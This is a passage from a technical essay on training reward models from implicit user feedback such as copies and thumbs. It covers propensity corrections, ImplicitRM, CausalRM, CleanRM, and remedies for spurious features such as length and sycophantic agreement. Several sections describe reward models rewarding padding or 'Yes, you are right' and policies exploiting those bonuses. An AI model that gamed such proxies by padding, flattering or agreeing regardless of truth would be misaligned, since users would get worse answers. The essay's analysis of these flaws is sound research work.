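where $o_i$ is 1 if case $i$ has a rating and 0 if not, $e_i$ is the model's error on it, and $\hat p_i$ is the estimated propensity. If the propensities are right, this equals the average error over all $N$ cases in expectation.

Copies need one more step, because a missing rating is visibly missing but an uncopied answer looks just like a rejected one. Let $s$ be the true chance that a text satisfies and $p$ the chance that a satisfied user copies it. The average of $Y$ is then $sp$, so the average of $Y/p$ is $s$. The loss can therefore use $Y/p$ where it would have used satisfaction itself:

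$$\frac{Y}{p}\,\ell_1 + \left(1-\frac{Y}{p}\right)\ell_0$$

In this formula, $\ell_1$ is the model's loss if the user was satisfied and $\ell_0$ is its loss if not. Each copied chat reply counts as ten satisfied users and *minus nine* dissatisfied ones, and each uncopied reply counts as one dissatisfied user. With 8 of the 100 chat replies copied, this gives $8 \times 10 = 80$ satisfied and $92 - 8 \times 9 = 20$ dissatisfied, which is correct. The same calculation for factual answers gives 60 and 40.

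The weights of ten make the estimate noisy. Among 100 chat replies, the number of copies varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 27 points. For factual answers it is about 6 points. More data reduces this error but doesn't correct a wrong propensity. If the developers believe that satisfied users copy 20% of chat replies instead of 10%, they will estimate satisfaction at 40% and rank chat below factual answers again. Any assumed propensity above 13.3% reverses the order.

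Doubly robust methods add a second model, which guesses the error for every case whether or not anyone reacted. Where there is a reaction, the method compares the guess with the actual error and adds the difference, weighted by inverse propensity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\hat e_i + \frac{o_i\,(e_i-\hat e_i)}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

Li and colleagues explain that the result is unbiased if either the guesses or the propensities are right. Small propensities remain a weakness, and *StableDR* lists instability and large variance among the known limitations. The method also offers no protection if both models are wrong in related ways, which seems likely when neither has any direct information about the people who gave no feedback.

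### How ImplicitRM divides up the uncopied answers

ImplicitRM is designed to learn satisfaction and propensity together. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which two small networks take as input. One predicts the chance of satisfaction, $s$, and the other predicts the chance of action, $p$. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. The two networks give their current values of $s$ and $p$ for each text.
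2. The method puts every copied text in the satisfied and active group, because no other group produces a copy. It spreads each uncopied text over the other three groups in proportion to their current probabilities. Leaving out a tiny constant, the satisfied and passive group gets a share of
$$w = \frac{s(1-p)}{1-sp}.$$
3. The satisfaction network takes a training step towards 1 for copied texts and towards $w$ for uncopied ones. The action network does the same with its own target, $p(1-s)/(1-sp)$. The targets stay fixed during the step, so that the networks can't lower their loss by changing them.

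With the true values for chat replies, $s = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the share $w$ is 78%. The eight copied replies plus 78% of the other 92 make 80 satisfied users, so the satisfaction network would not change.

Wang and colleagues prove that the objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. They add the probabilities of the two satisfied groups to get the probability that the user was satisfied, given the text and whether they copied it, then average over copied and uncopied cases to get the overall probability of satisfaction. But computing the correct group probabilities requires the correct $s$ and $p$, and $s$ is what the method is supposed to find.

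A copy rate of 8% fits a satisfaction rate of 80% with a propensity of 10% as well as it fits 10% with 80%, and the procedure stops changing its estimates at any pair whose product is 8%. Suppose both networks start at 50% for every text and can adjust freely for each kind of text. For uncopied texts $w$ is then one third, and after one full round the estimates of satisfaction and action for chat replies are both $8 + 92/3 = 38.7$%. Both keep falling and settle at 28.3%, the square root of 8%. For factual answers both settle at 69.3%, the square root of 48%. These estimates maximize the likelihood, but factual answers still score far above chat replies.

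ImplicitRM won't produce exactly these numbers, because real networks don't start out exactly equal and have to give similar scores to similar texts. These conditions could move the estimates closer to the truth or further from it. Estimates of 80% and 10% fit the data no better than 28.3% and 28.3%.

The derivation also assumes that, for a given text, users who liked it and users who didn't are equally inclined to act. This assumption matters a good deal for thumbs and star ratings but hardly matters for copying, since the log never shows what a dissatisfied user was inclined to do.

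### How much the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three collections of rated answers. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has grades for how harmful an answer is. The researchers split the ratings at the median into satisfying and unsatisfying, hid some of the satisfying ones from the training data to imitate a log, and left the test data complete. They scored predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

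| $R^2$ on the complete test labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (uncopied = bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best rival method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The gains are large over the naive method and between 0.03 and 0.05 over the best rival, which in each case is a method for positive and unlabelled data or for wrong labels. Inverse-propensity weighting did badly here partly because Wang and colleagues adapted it by treating uncopied answers as negatives, without the extra step described above for copied answers.

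$R^2$ also favors methods that get the overall level right. Suppose half the answers are satisfying, half of those have a recorded reaction, and a naive model separates good answers from bad perfectly. It scores the good ones at 0.5 and the bad ones at 0, so its $R^2$ is only 0.5. Doubling the scores would raise $R^2$ to 1, but the ranking, which matters most to a policy, is already correct.

The simulated logs also don't contain the reversal between factual answers and chat that the method is meant to correct, because of how the missing reactions were generated. The simulated probability of action was $0.5^{1-Y^*}$, which is 1 for a satisfying answer and 0.5 for an unsatisfying one. Wang and colleagues then masked positive cases at random until a chosen share of the satisfying answers had a recorded reaction. The 0.5 has no effect on the log, because an unsatisfying answer never yields a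 copy. Every satisfying answer therefore had the same chance of a reaction if the formula used the yes-or-no labels, and better answers had a higher chance if it used the original graded scores. In both cases, answers that people like more are at least as likely to be copied as answers they like less.

Accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues froze the action network, and they conclude from this ablation that propensities vary between texts. But a network frozen at the wrong overall level would also lose accuracy, even if every text had the same propensity.

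On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method fell from about 0.65 when one in ten satisfying answers had a recorded reaction to about 0.10 when nine in ten did. For rare signals such as copying a chat reply, some correction for the missing positives is clearly better than none, at least if they go missing roughly as they do in the simulation.

The default language model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, was already a trained reward model, so its internal representation could separate good answers from bad before the experiment began. This makes the task of the small network on top easier than it would be with raw text. Wang and colleagues also tried five general language models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA2 families on PKU-SafeRLHF. $R^2$ rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 0.613 to 0.806 with the 32-billion-parameter version. The gain therefore doesn't depend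 on starting from a reward model, though harmfulness is probably one of the easier qualities for any modern language model to detect.

Wang and colleagues then trained two policies with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, using an algorithm that compares four answers to each prompt. A difference in scale alone should have little effect on this comparison, so the results are better evidence than $R^2$ of whether the reward improved.

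| Share of answers judged safe | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, naive reward | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, naive reward | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

The improvement is consistent, and on Qwen2.5-7B unsafe answers to HarmBench's attacks fell by more than half. But the judge, another language model, was told to count a firm refusal as safe even if it was curt, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. The runs lasted 20 steps, and the table contains no measure of helpfulness. These results are good evidence that the corrected reward taught the policies to refuse more reliably, but they don't show whether copies from real users would teach a chatbot to satisfy them.

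### Reactions that are sometimes wrong

ImplicitRM treats every copy action as a sign of satisfaction, and Wang and colleagues leave misclicks to later work. Their other method, CausalRM, addresses both wrong and missing reactions by combining propensity weights with a corrected loss that is meant to equal, on average, the loss on error-free feedback. (An unrelated method from 2026 has the same name.)

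Li and colleagues had already put these two pieces together for recommender systems, in a paper that shares some of its authors with CausalRM, and their derivation shows how such a loss works. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a satisfied user leaves a negative rating and $\nu$ the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a positive one. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ as before, the corrected losses $\tilde\ell_1$ for a positive rating and $\tilde\ell_0$ for a negative one have to satisfy two equations:

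$$(1-\mu)\,\tilde\ell_1+\mu\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_1 \qquad\qquad \nu\,\tilde\ell_1+(1-\nu)\,\tilde\ell_0=\ell_0$$

The left one says that a satisfied user's rating, right or wrong, should produce the loss for a satisfied user on average. The right one says the same for a dissatisfied user. Solving them gives

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu} \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

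Suppose 10% of satisfied raters hit the wrong thumb and 20% of dissatisfied raters give a thumbs up out of politeness. The corrected loss is then $1.14\,\ell_1 - 0.14\,\ell_0$ for a thumbs up and $1.29\,\ell_0 - 0.29\,\ell_1$ for a thumbs down. The thumbs down gets the larger correction because dissatisfied raters give the wrong rating more often. If the two error rates add up to nearly 1, ratings carry almost no information and the corrections become very large. Li and colleagues then divide each corrected loss by the probability that the user rates at all.

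Thumbs have an advantage over copies because the log shows when a user gave neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down. Developers can therefore estimate the propensity to rate a given response directly, as the share of its readers who rated it. But if only the text determines whether people rate, the average rating of each text is already right, and weights based on this propensity only keep rarely rated texts from having too little influence on the model.

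Wang and colleagues instead assume that people react to responses they feel strongly about. Suppose 100 people read the same response and 70 are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied readers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, there are on average 3.5 positive and 6 negative ratings. Only 37% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the readers were satisfied. The propensity for this response is 9.5%, and dividing both counts by it leaves the positive share at 37%. The correction would need separate propensities for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same text, but the log doesn't show which of the readers who left no rating were satisfied.

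Wang and colleagues report gains in later training of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. They again tested the reward model on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. These datasets contain complete ratings from annotators or a language model, so the researchers had to add the errors and gaps artificially. The results show that the corrections can work when the researchers choose the pattern of errors and gaps.

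### What could separate satisfaction from habit

Li and colleagues find the error rates by assuming that the data contain at least one case that is certain to satisfy the user and one that is certain not to, though nobody has to know which cases these are. If the lowest chance of a positive rating anywhere is 20%, those positives must all be mistakes, so $\nu$ is 20%. If the highest is 90%, $\mu$ is 10%. As they say, the assumption is easy to meet among thousands of ratings. But the method also requires the error rates to be the same everywhere, and it relies on a model's most extreme predictions, which are often the least reliable.

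The same method works for copying only if propensity, the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer, is constant. Some factual answers probably satisfy everyone, so if users copy 80% of those, the propensity for factual answers is 80%. If users copy 8% of chat replies, applying the same propensity would give a satisfaction rate of 10%, which is too low if satisfied users copy chat replies less often than factual answers.

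Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, let the error rates vary from one text to the next. They state that such rates are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". This applies directly to ImplicitRM, although the paper, which shares several authors with it, doesn't draw the connection. The chance of a positive record for a text $x$ is

$$P(Y=1\mid x) = \big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,s(x)+\nu(x).$$

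If dissatisfied users never copy, $\nu(x)$ is zero. When a satisfied user doesn't copy, that counts as an error, so $1-\mu(x)$ is the propensity $p(x)$. This leaves $p(x)\,s(x)$, the same product as before.

CleanRM therefore uses a small set of clean labels. A network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each text, and CleanRM uses them to convert each noisy label $Y$ into an estimated preference, $(Y-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. It then trains the network to make the pairs of texts and estimated preferences match the clean set as closely as possible. It measures the match by optimal transport, the least total distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The reward model then trains on the corrected loss.

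Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the clean training data for this purpose and raised $R^2$ from −0.187 to 0.343 on HelpSteer, from 0.383 to 0.483 on UltraFeedback and from 0.652 to 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When they used a single error rate for all texts, $R^2$ on HelpSteer was 0.100, so the variation between texts mattered. They also simulated the noise, using a reward model trained on clean labels to decide how often each label flipped. Their default backbone was the same trained reward model as ImplicitRM's. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the clean 5% alone, which might do quite well with that backbone.

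Developers could get such labels for chat replies by asking a random sample of users whether the reply was good. If 160 out of 200 say yes, satisfaction is 80%, give or take 5.5 points, and a copy rate of 8% then implies a propensity of 10%. This works only if nearly everyone answers, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to respond. Making the copy button bigger for a random half of users would show only the relative change in propensity. If copying doubled from 8% to 16%, the propensity must have doubled too, but it could have gone from 10% to 20% with satisfaction at 80%, or from 40% to 80% with satisfaction at 20%.

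A second signal can help estimate satisfaction without a survey, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose users copy 8% of chat replies, give 4% a thumbs up, and do both for 0.4%. If satisfied users decide whether to copy a reply independently of whether to give it a thumbs up, they are satisfied with $0.08 \times 0.04 / 0.004 = 80\%$ of replies. But some people react to everything. If that raised the overlap to 1%, the same formula would give 32%.

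Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert auditing or repeated annotation. Both are easier to arrange than a survey that everyone answers. However, an expert reading the question about the lock doesn't know whether the tenant or the parent asked it. For a question like that, a label is clean only if the expert judges by the user's own aim.

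## Text features that occur together: length, format and agreement

A reward model can credit the wrong feature of a text even when texts are randomly assigned to readers and every reader rates sincerely. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the causal value of each whole text. But the reward model must also score texts that nobody has rated, so it has to infer which features of the rated texts led to their ratings. Those features often occur together. Long answers, for example, are often thorough too.

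Suppose each of 1,000 answers goes to a randomly chosen rater, and raters approve 70% of thorough answers and 40% of superficial ones, regardless of length.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 450 answers, 315 approved | 50 answers, 35 approved |
| Thin | 50 answers, 20 approved | 450 answers, 180 approved |
| All | 500 answers, 335 approved (67%) | 500 answers, 215 approved (43%) |

Raters approve long answers far more often here, even though length itself has no effect on approval. Random assignment balanced the raters across long and short answers, but the answers still differed in other ways, such as thoroughness, because they had already been written. Thoroughness is a confounder, as price was in the listing example, but it is a property of the text itself.

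A model that reads the text can in principle compare long and short answers that are equally thorough, and find no difference in their ratings. The comparison depends on the 100 answers whose length and thoroughness don't match. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement latent positivity, which is the overlap condition applied to features of the text. They point out that complete answers are rarely succinct, and that questions about work rarely get informal replies. No amount of such data can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and separating features that usually occur together takes more data than if they were unrelated. In ordinary regression, a correlation of $\rho$ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The correlation in the table is 0.8, so developers would need about 2.8 times as many ratings to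 estimate the effects as precisely as with unrelated features.

This calculation assumes somebody has labelled each answer as thorough or thin. A reward model gets only the text and has to learn to detect such features, and length is much easier to detect than thoroughness. A model that couldn't detect thoroughness at all would attribute the full 24 points to length, no matter how many ratings it was trained on.

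### Raters who really do prefer length

In the table, length is only correlated with quality, but raters might also like long answers for their length, perhaps because it looks like effort. Suppose padding an answer with empty sentences raises its approval rate by 10 points. An experiment that padded randomly chosen answers would find this effect. A reward model that assigned 10 points to length would correctly capture its causal effect on ratings but would overstate the value of padded answers, since the padding helps nobody.

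Both cases probably occur in the same datasets. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, cite earlier studies in which human annotators and language models often preferred the longer answer even when the content was the same. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The two cases need different remedies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature and asking people to choose between them. If length merely accompanies quality, such pairs will show that length alone doesn't affect raters' choices. If raters like longer answers, the pairs will confirm this, and the reward model will learn the preference more accurately than before. Somebody then has to decide, independently of the ratings, that length shouldn't count.

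Differences between raters can sometimes help separate genuine features from spurious ones. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that each rater's reward depends on some of a text's features, and look for the features that all raters share. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, the shared features are accuracy and clarity. They prove that this procedure can recover the genuine features, assuming, among other things, that rewards are linear, that every rater responds to every genuine feature, and that no spurious feature appeals to every rater. If all raters like length, the procedure can't distinguish it from a genuine feature. It also discards accuracy if even one rater never checks facts.

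Ng and colleagues' experiments use an easier setting, in which the developer says which feature is suspect. One concerns sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Each prompt contains a question and the user's tentative answer. Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that the phrase usually accompanied the correct answer, then weakened that link to varying degrees in the test data. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time and theirs 63%, compared with 49% for random scores.

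In a second test, positive shoe reviews in the training data were about colour and negative ones about size. Worst-case accuracy rose from 31% with the ordinary model to 60% with the proposed one, which leaves out the part of its learned representation meant to hold the spurious information. A reward model trained on the whole representation reached 55%, so most of the gain seems to come from the new representation and not from leaving part of it out. Leaving that part out did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

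### Truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what correlated features do to a reward model when the true reward is known. They used UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness ($z_1$) and for following instructions ($z_2$). They ignored the dataset's overall preferences and computed their own:

$$r = \tfrac14 z_1 + \tfrac34 z_2$$

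The answer with the higher $r$ won, and ties were broken at random. The reward model was trained on the texts and the winners, but not on the two scores. It was a small network on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3-8B.

The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In the first, an answer's advantage in truthfulness was unrelated to its advantage in following instructions. In the others, the correlation between the two advantages was 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They tested the model trained on each set on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. In the second test set, the correlation was −0.8.

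| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by 6.7 points on reversed pairs but hardly changes on similar pairs, so a developer who tests only on held-out data from the same source would barely notice a problem.

The correlation accounts for only part of the gap between the two columns. Reversed pairs would be harder even without it, because the better answer's disadvantage on one score partly offsets its advantage on the other. An answer that is 2 points better on both scores wins by 2, while one that is 2 points better at following instructions and 2 points less truthful wins by only 1. This probably explains why even the model trained without the correlation loses 4.8 points on reversed pairs.

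Pairs in which one answer is better on both scores can't teach a model how to weigh the scores, since any positive weights give the right winner. Only conflicting pairs can. If the advantages follow a bell curve, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate that the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The share of pairs in which the two features favor different responses is 50% at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9. Out of 15,000 pairs, the model therefore learns the weights from about 7,500 in the first case and 2,150 in the second.

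Across UltraFeedback the two scores have a correlation of 0.63, so the third row of the table is close to ordinary conditions. However, no human judgement entered the labels. Both features deserved some weight, so the experiment shows a model giving two real qualities the wrong relative weights. The same error can occur with length, whose proper weight may be zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as statistical, because every combination still occurs and unlimited data would solve it. In the log of titles and bookings without prices, by contrast, more rows would never have helped.

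### Measuring what a reward model responds to

A developer can't measure how much a finished reward model rewards length itself by comparing its average scores for long and short answers. The long answers may score higher because they are thorough, so this comparison repeats the mistake in the table of 1,000 answers.

A developer can have a reward model score any number of versions of the same text, but it is hard to get a second version that differs only in length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) ask the language model GPT-4o to write one, with an instruction to make the answer shorter or longer and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still makes other changes. For example, it nearly always corrects typos and tends to tidy the formatting.

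Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. A long answer becomes a short one and then a long one again, and the comparison uses only the two rewritten versions. Suppose being long adds $\tau$ to the score and GPT-4o's tidying adds $e$. For an answer that was long to begin with:

- Original minus short rewrite gives $\tau - e$, because only the short version has been tidied.
- Long rewrite minus short rewrite gives $(\tau + e) - e = \tau$.

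For an answer that was originally short, a single rewrite gives $\tau + e$. The errors for the two groups have opposite signs, so they might cancel in the overall average, but only if both groups need the same amount of tidying.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into some of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to start with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Over the whole set, the error of the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew as the researchers added typos, while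 the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also tested length on a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend on whether a review is positive, not on how long it is. As they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, and lowered the share for negative reviews, the naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply. The single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and the RATE estimate again stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

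When applied to several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive comparison did, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model built to correct an earlier model's length bias. The improvement was smaller than the naive comparison indicated, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

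Reber and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for the double rewrite to work: its side effects are the same in both directions, and they affect the score additively. The first is least convincing when the feature is length, because a model must drop something to shorten an answer and add something to lengthen it, whether useful detail or padding. RATE therefore measures the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when asked for a longer text. The result also describes only the reward model. If raters like length and the reward model has learned this, RATE will report a real effect but won't show whether longer answers deserve higher scores.

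### Training a reward model to ignore surface features

Early work dealt with one known feature at a time, usually length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite studies in which reward models, or the policies trained on them, improved their results considerably just by favouring longer answers. ODIN, a 2024 method, addresses this by giving the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. Other researchers found similar problems with formatting.

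Correcting for length alone leaves the other shortcuts in place. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets of answers to questions about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs, so even the direction of the correlation varied. Reward models trained on the text without the images were nearly as accurate on data from the same source as models that saw the images, even when the test pairs were balanced for length. In one dataset, the bad answers were good ones with false details inserted, and the models had learned to give lower scores to irrelevant description. Models that saw the images averaged 91.4% accuracy on data like their training set and 68.1% on the other datasets.

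CROME, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), is meant to deal with surface features without naming them. A language model lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. Each rewrite forms a "causal pair" with its original, and the better version is labelled the winner.

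Such a pair can still teach the wrong lesson, because a more complete answer is usually longer too. CROME therefore adds "neutral pairs", which attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Two answers about volcanoes are equally useless to someone asking about income tax, so if the reward model still prefers the longer one, it must be responding to something other than usefulness. With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

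$$-\sum_{\text{original and causal pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{neutral pairs}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12})+\log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, the loss on a tied pair is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. The table gives the accuracy of a Gemma-2-9B reward model that reads both answers at once. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers written for other prompts.

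| | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The average also rose for the two other base models and for reward models that score one answer at a time. But CROME did worse than RRM on hard chat in three of the six comparisons.

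Some of the gain probably comes from knowledge about quality that the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passes on through the causal pairs. When the researchers replaced it with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, CROME's lead over RRM shrank by about half, from 5.3 points to 2.6. They reasonably take the remaining lead as evidence that the method itself works. The neutral pairs also contributed, since every version with some kind of neutral pair was more robust than one with causal pairs alone. On a benchmark that paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text, CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but it still lost about 20% of its RewardBench accuracy, compared with about 22% for RRM.

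**The factored method** changes the model and leaves the data alone. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into two parts, one "causal" and one "non-causal". Only the causal part feeds the reward. A penalty limits how much information it can carry, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that neither ends up empty. An extra network tries to predict the winner from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make that network fail. (This is the other method called CausalRM.)

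It is unclear why this would remove a spurious feature. If length predicts the winner in the training data, the extra network can use it, so training will remove length from the non-causal part. The objective has no other information about which features are spurious. Only the limit on the causal part can offer any protection, and it may remove length along with other information.

Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score then gives the phrase a bonus of $2\log 4$, or about 2.8, which would outweigh most differences in quality. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, by 4.0 for InfoRM, which uses an information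 limit without the split, and by 1.7 for Yang and colleagues' method, which uses both. The limit alone therefore gave most of the protection. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said.

On clean data, their model averaged 72.3% on dialogue and 70.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.6% and 67.9% for the ordinary model. Policies trained on its mathematics rewards got 74.0% of final answers right, up from 67.8%. They also report that its scores for preferred mathematics answers hardly varied with length, while the other models gave longer answers lower scores. This is weaker evidence because the answers came from different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the overall level of scores for each problem arbitrary. A relationship between length and score across problems therefore needn't affect which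 answer the policy favours on any one problem.

Kim and colleagues used **length counterfactuals** to test for length bias alone. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content at a different length, and versions with different content at the same length. They called a pair length-biased if a reference reward model's choice changed in more than half of the comparisons where only length was meant to differ. By this measure, 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because the researchers had picked pairs where length bias was likely. Each comparison also used a single rewrite, so some of the changes in choice may have come from GPT-4o-mini tidying the text.

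For each biased pair, the researchers added the same comparison at equal length, labelled with the new winner. They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content. They then tested the retrained model on human choices from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter answer. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it went from choosing the longer answer about three times in four to performing at about chance. Its average on RewardBench was also close to 50%, before and after. On these tests, retraining reduced the model's preference for longer answers but did not much improve its ability to identify the better answer.

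The policies trained on the rewards give a better impression. Kim and colleagues compared their answers with those of LLaMA-2-7B-chat:

| Reward used in training | Wins | Wins after adjusting for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Length counterfactuals | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The new policy's answers are 45% shorter and win slightly more often even without the adjustment. ODIN, which Kim and colleagues rebuilt on the same base model, shortened answers about as much but made them worse.

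### Features that matter in some tasks

Making a reward model invariant to a feature causes errors if the feature is irrelevant in one task and important in another. The best level of conciseness differs between a summary and a story, as in the earlier example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. A numbered list suits a recipe but not a letter of condolence. A reward model that ignored length and format everywhere would give the wrong scores in all of these tasks.

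Kim and colleagues' method holds content fixed, so an answer that needs to be longer can still score higher for its content, but padding does not raise the score. This is only a partial solution, because they assume that content and length can be separated cleanly. If a user asks for two sentences, length is part of what makes the answer right, and a longer version with the same meaning is worse.

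CROME handles this better in principle. Its list of qualities can include brevity where brevity matters, and its ties apply only when neither answer is relevant to the question. A reward model trained this way can still score a detailed proof above a sketchy one. But it could also satisfy the ties by learning to recognise irrelevant answers, and still reward length in relevant ones. The better results on paraphrased and padded text suggest that what the model learns from the ties carries over at least partly to relevant answers.

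The factored method can in principle adapt too, because its input includes both the prompt and the answer. Its causal part could represent whether an answer is about the right length for the question, instead of length alone. Yang and colleagues' length test wouldn't show whether it does, because success on that test means the score doesn't change with length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would keep the features of the prompt in the model and collect data in which each feature of the answer varies within each kind of task. For example, both summaries and stories would have to come in long and short versions. This addresses the objection directly but quickly becomes expensive, because five yes-or-no features and ten kinds of task make 320 combinations. They also suggest asking raters for their reasons, which could show where such variation is most needed. Another option is to subtract a confounder's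 estimated contribution from the reward, which doesn't require the reward to be independent of the confounder.

Agreement is a harder case than length because whether a chatbot should agree with a user depends on whether the user is right. Training pairs that differ only in a phrase such as "Yes, you are right" can remove the reward model's bonus for that phrase, but judging whether the user is right still takes knowledge of the subject.

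## What training does with a reward that contains a spurious term

Training can make a phrase such as "Yes, you are right" common even if the reward model gives it only a small bonus. The phrase's frequency after training depends on the size of the bonus and on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. For the standard objective, this dependence has an exact formula.

### From a small bonus to a common phrase

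The objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. To find the best policy for a single prompt $x$, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each text by $e^{r(x,t)/\beta}$, and divide by whatever number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(t\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid x)\,e^{r(x,t)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into

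$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to give the reward, so DPO aims at a policy of the same form.

The number $Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two texts for the same prompt:

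$$\frac{\pi^*(t_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(t_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,t_1)-r(x,t_2))/\beta}$$

If two texts differ only in a phrase with an unearned bonus $b$, training multiplies the odds of the version with the phrase by $e^{b/\beta}$ relative to the version without it. The phrase's overall odds grow by the same factor if texts with and without it otherwise have similar scores.

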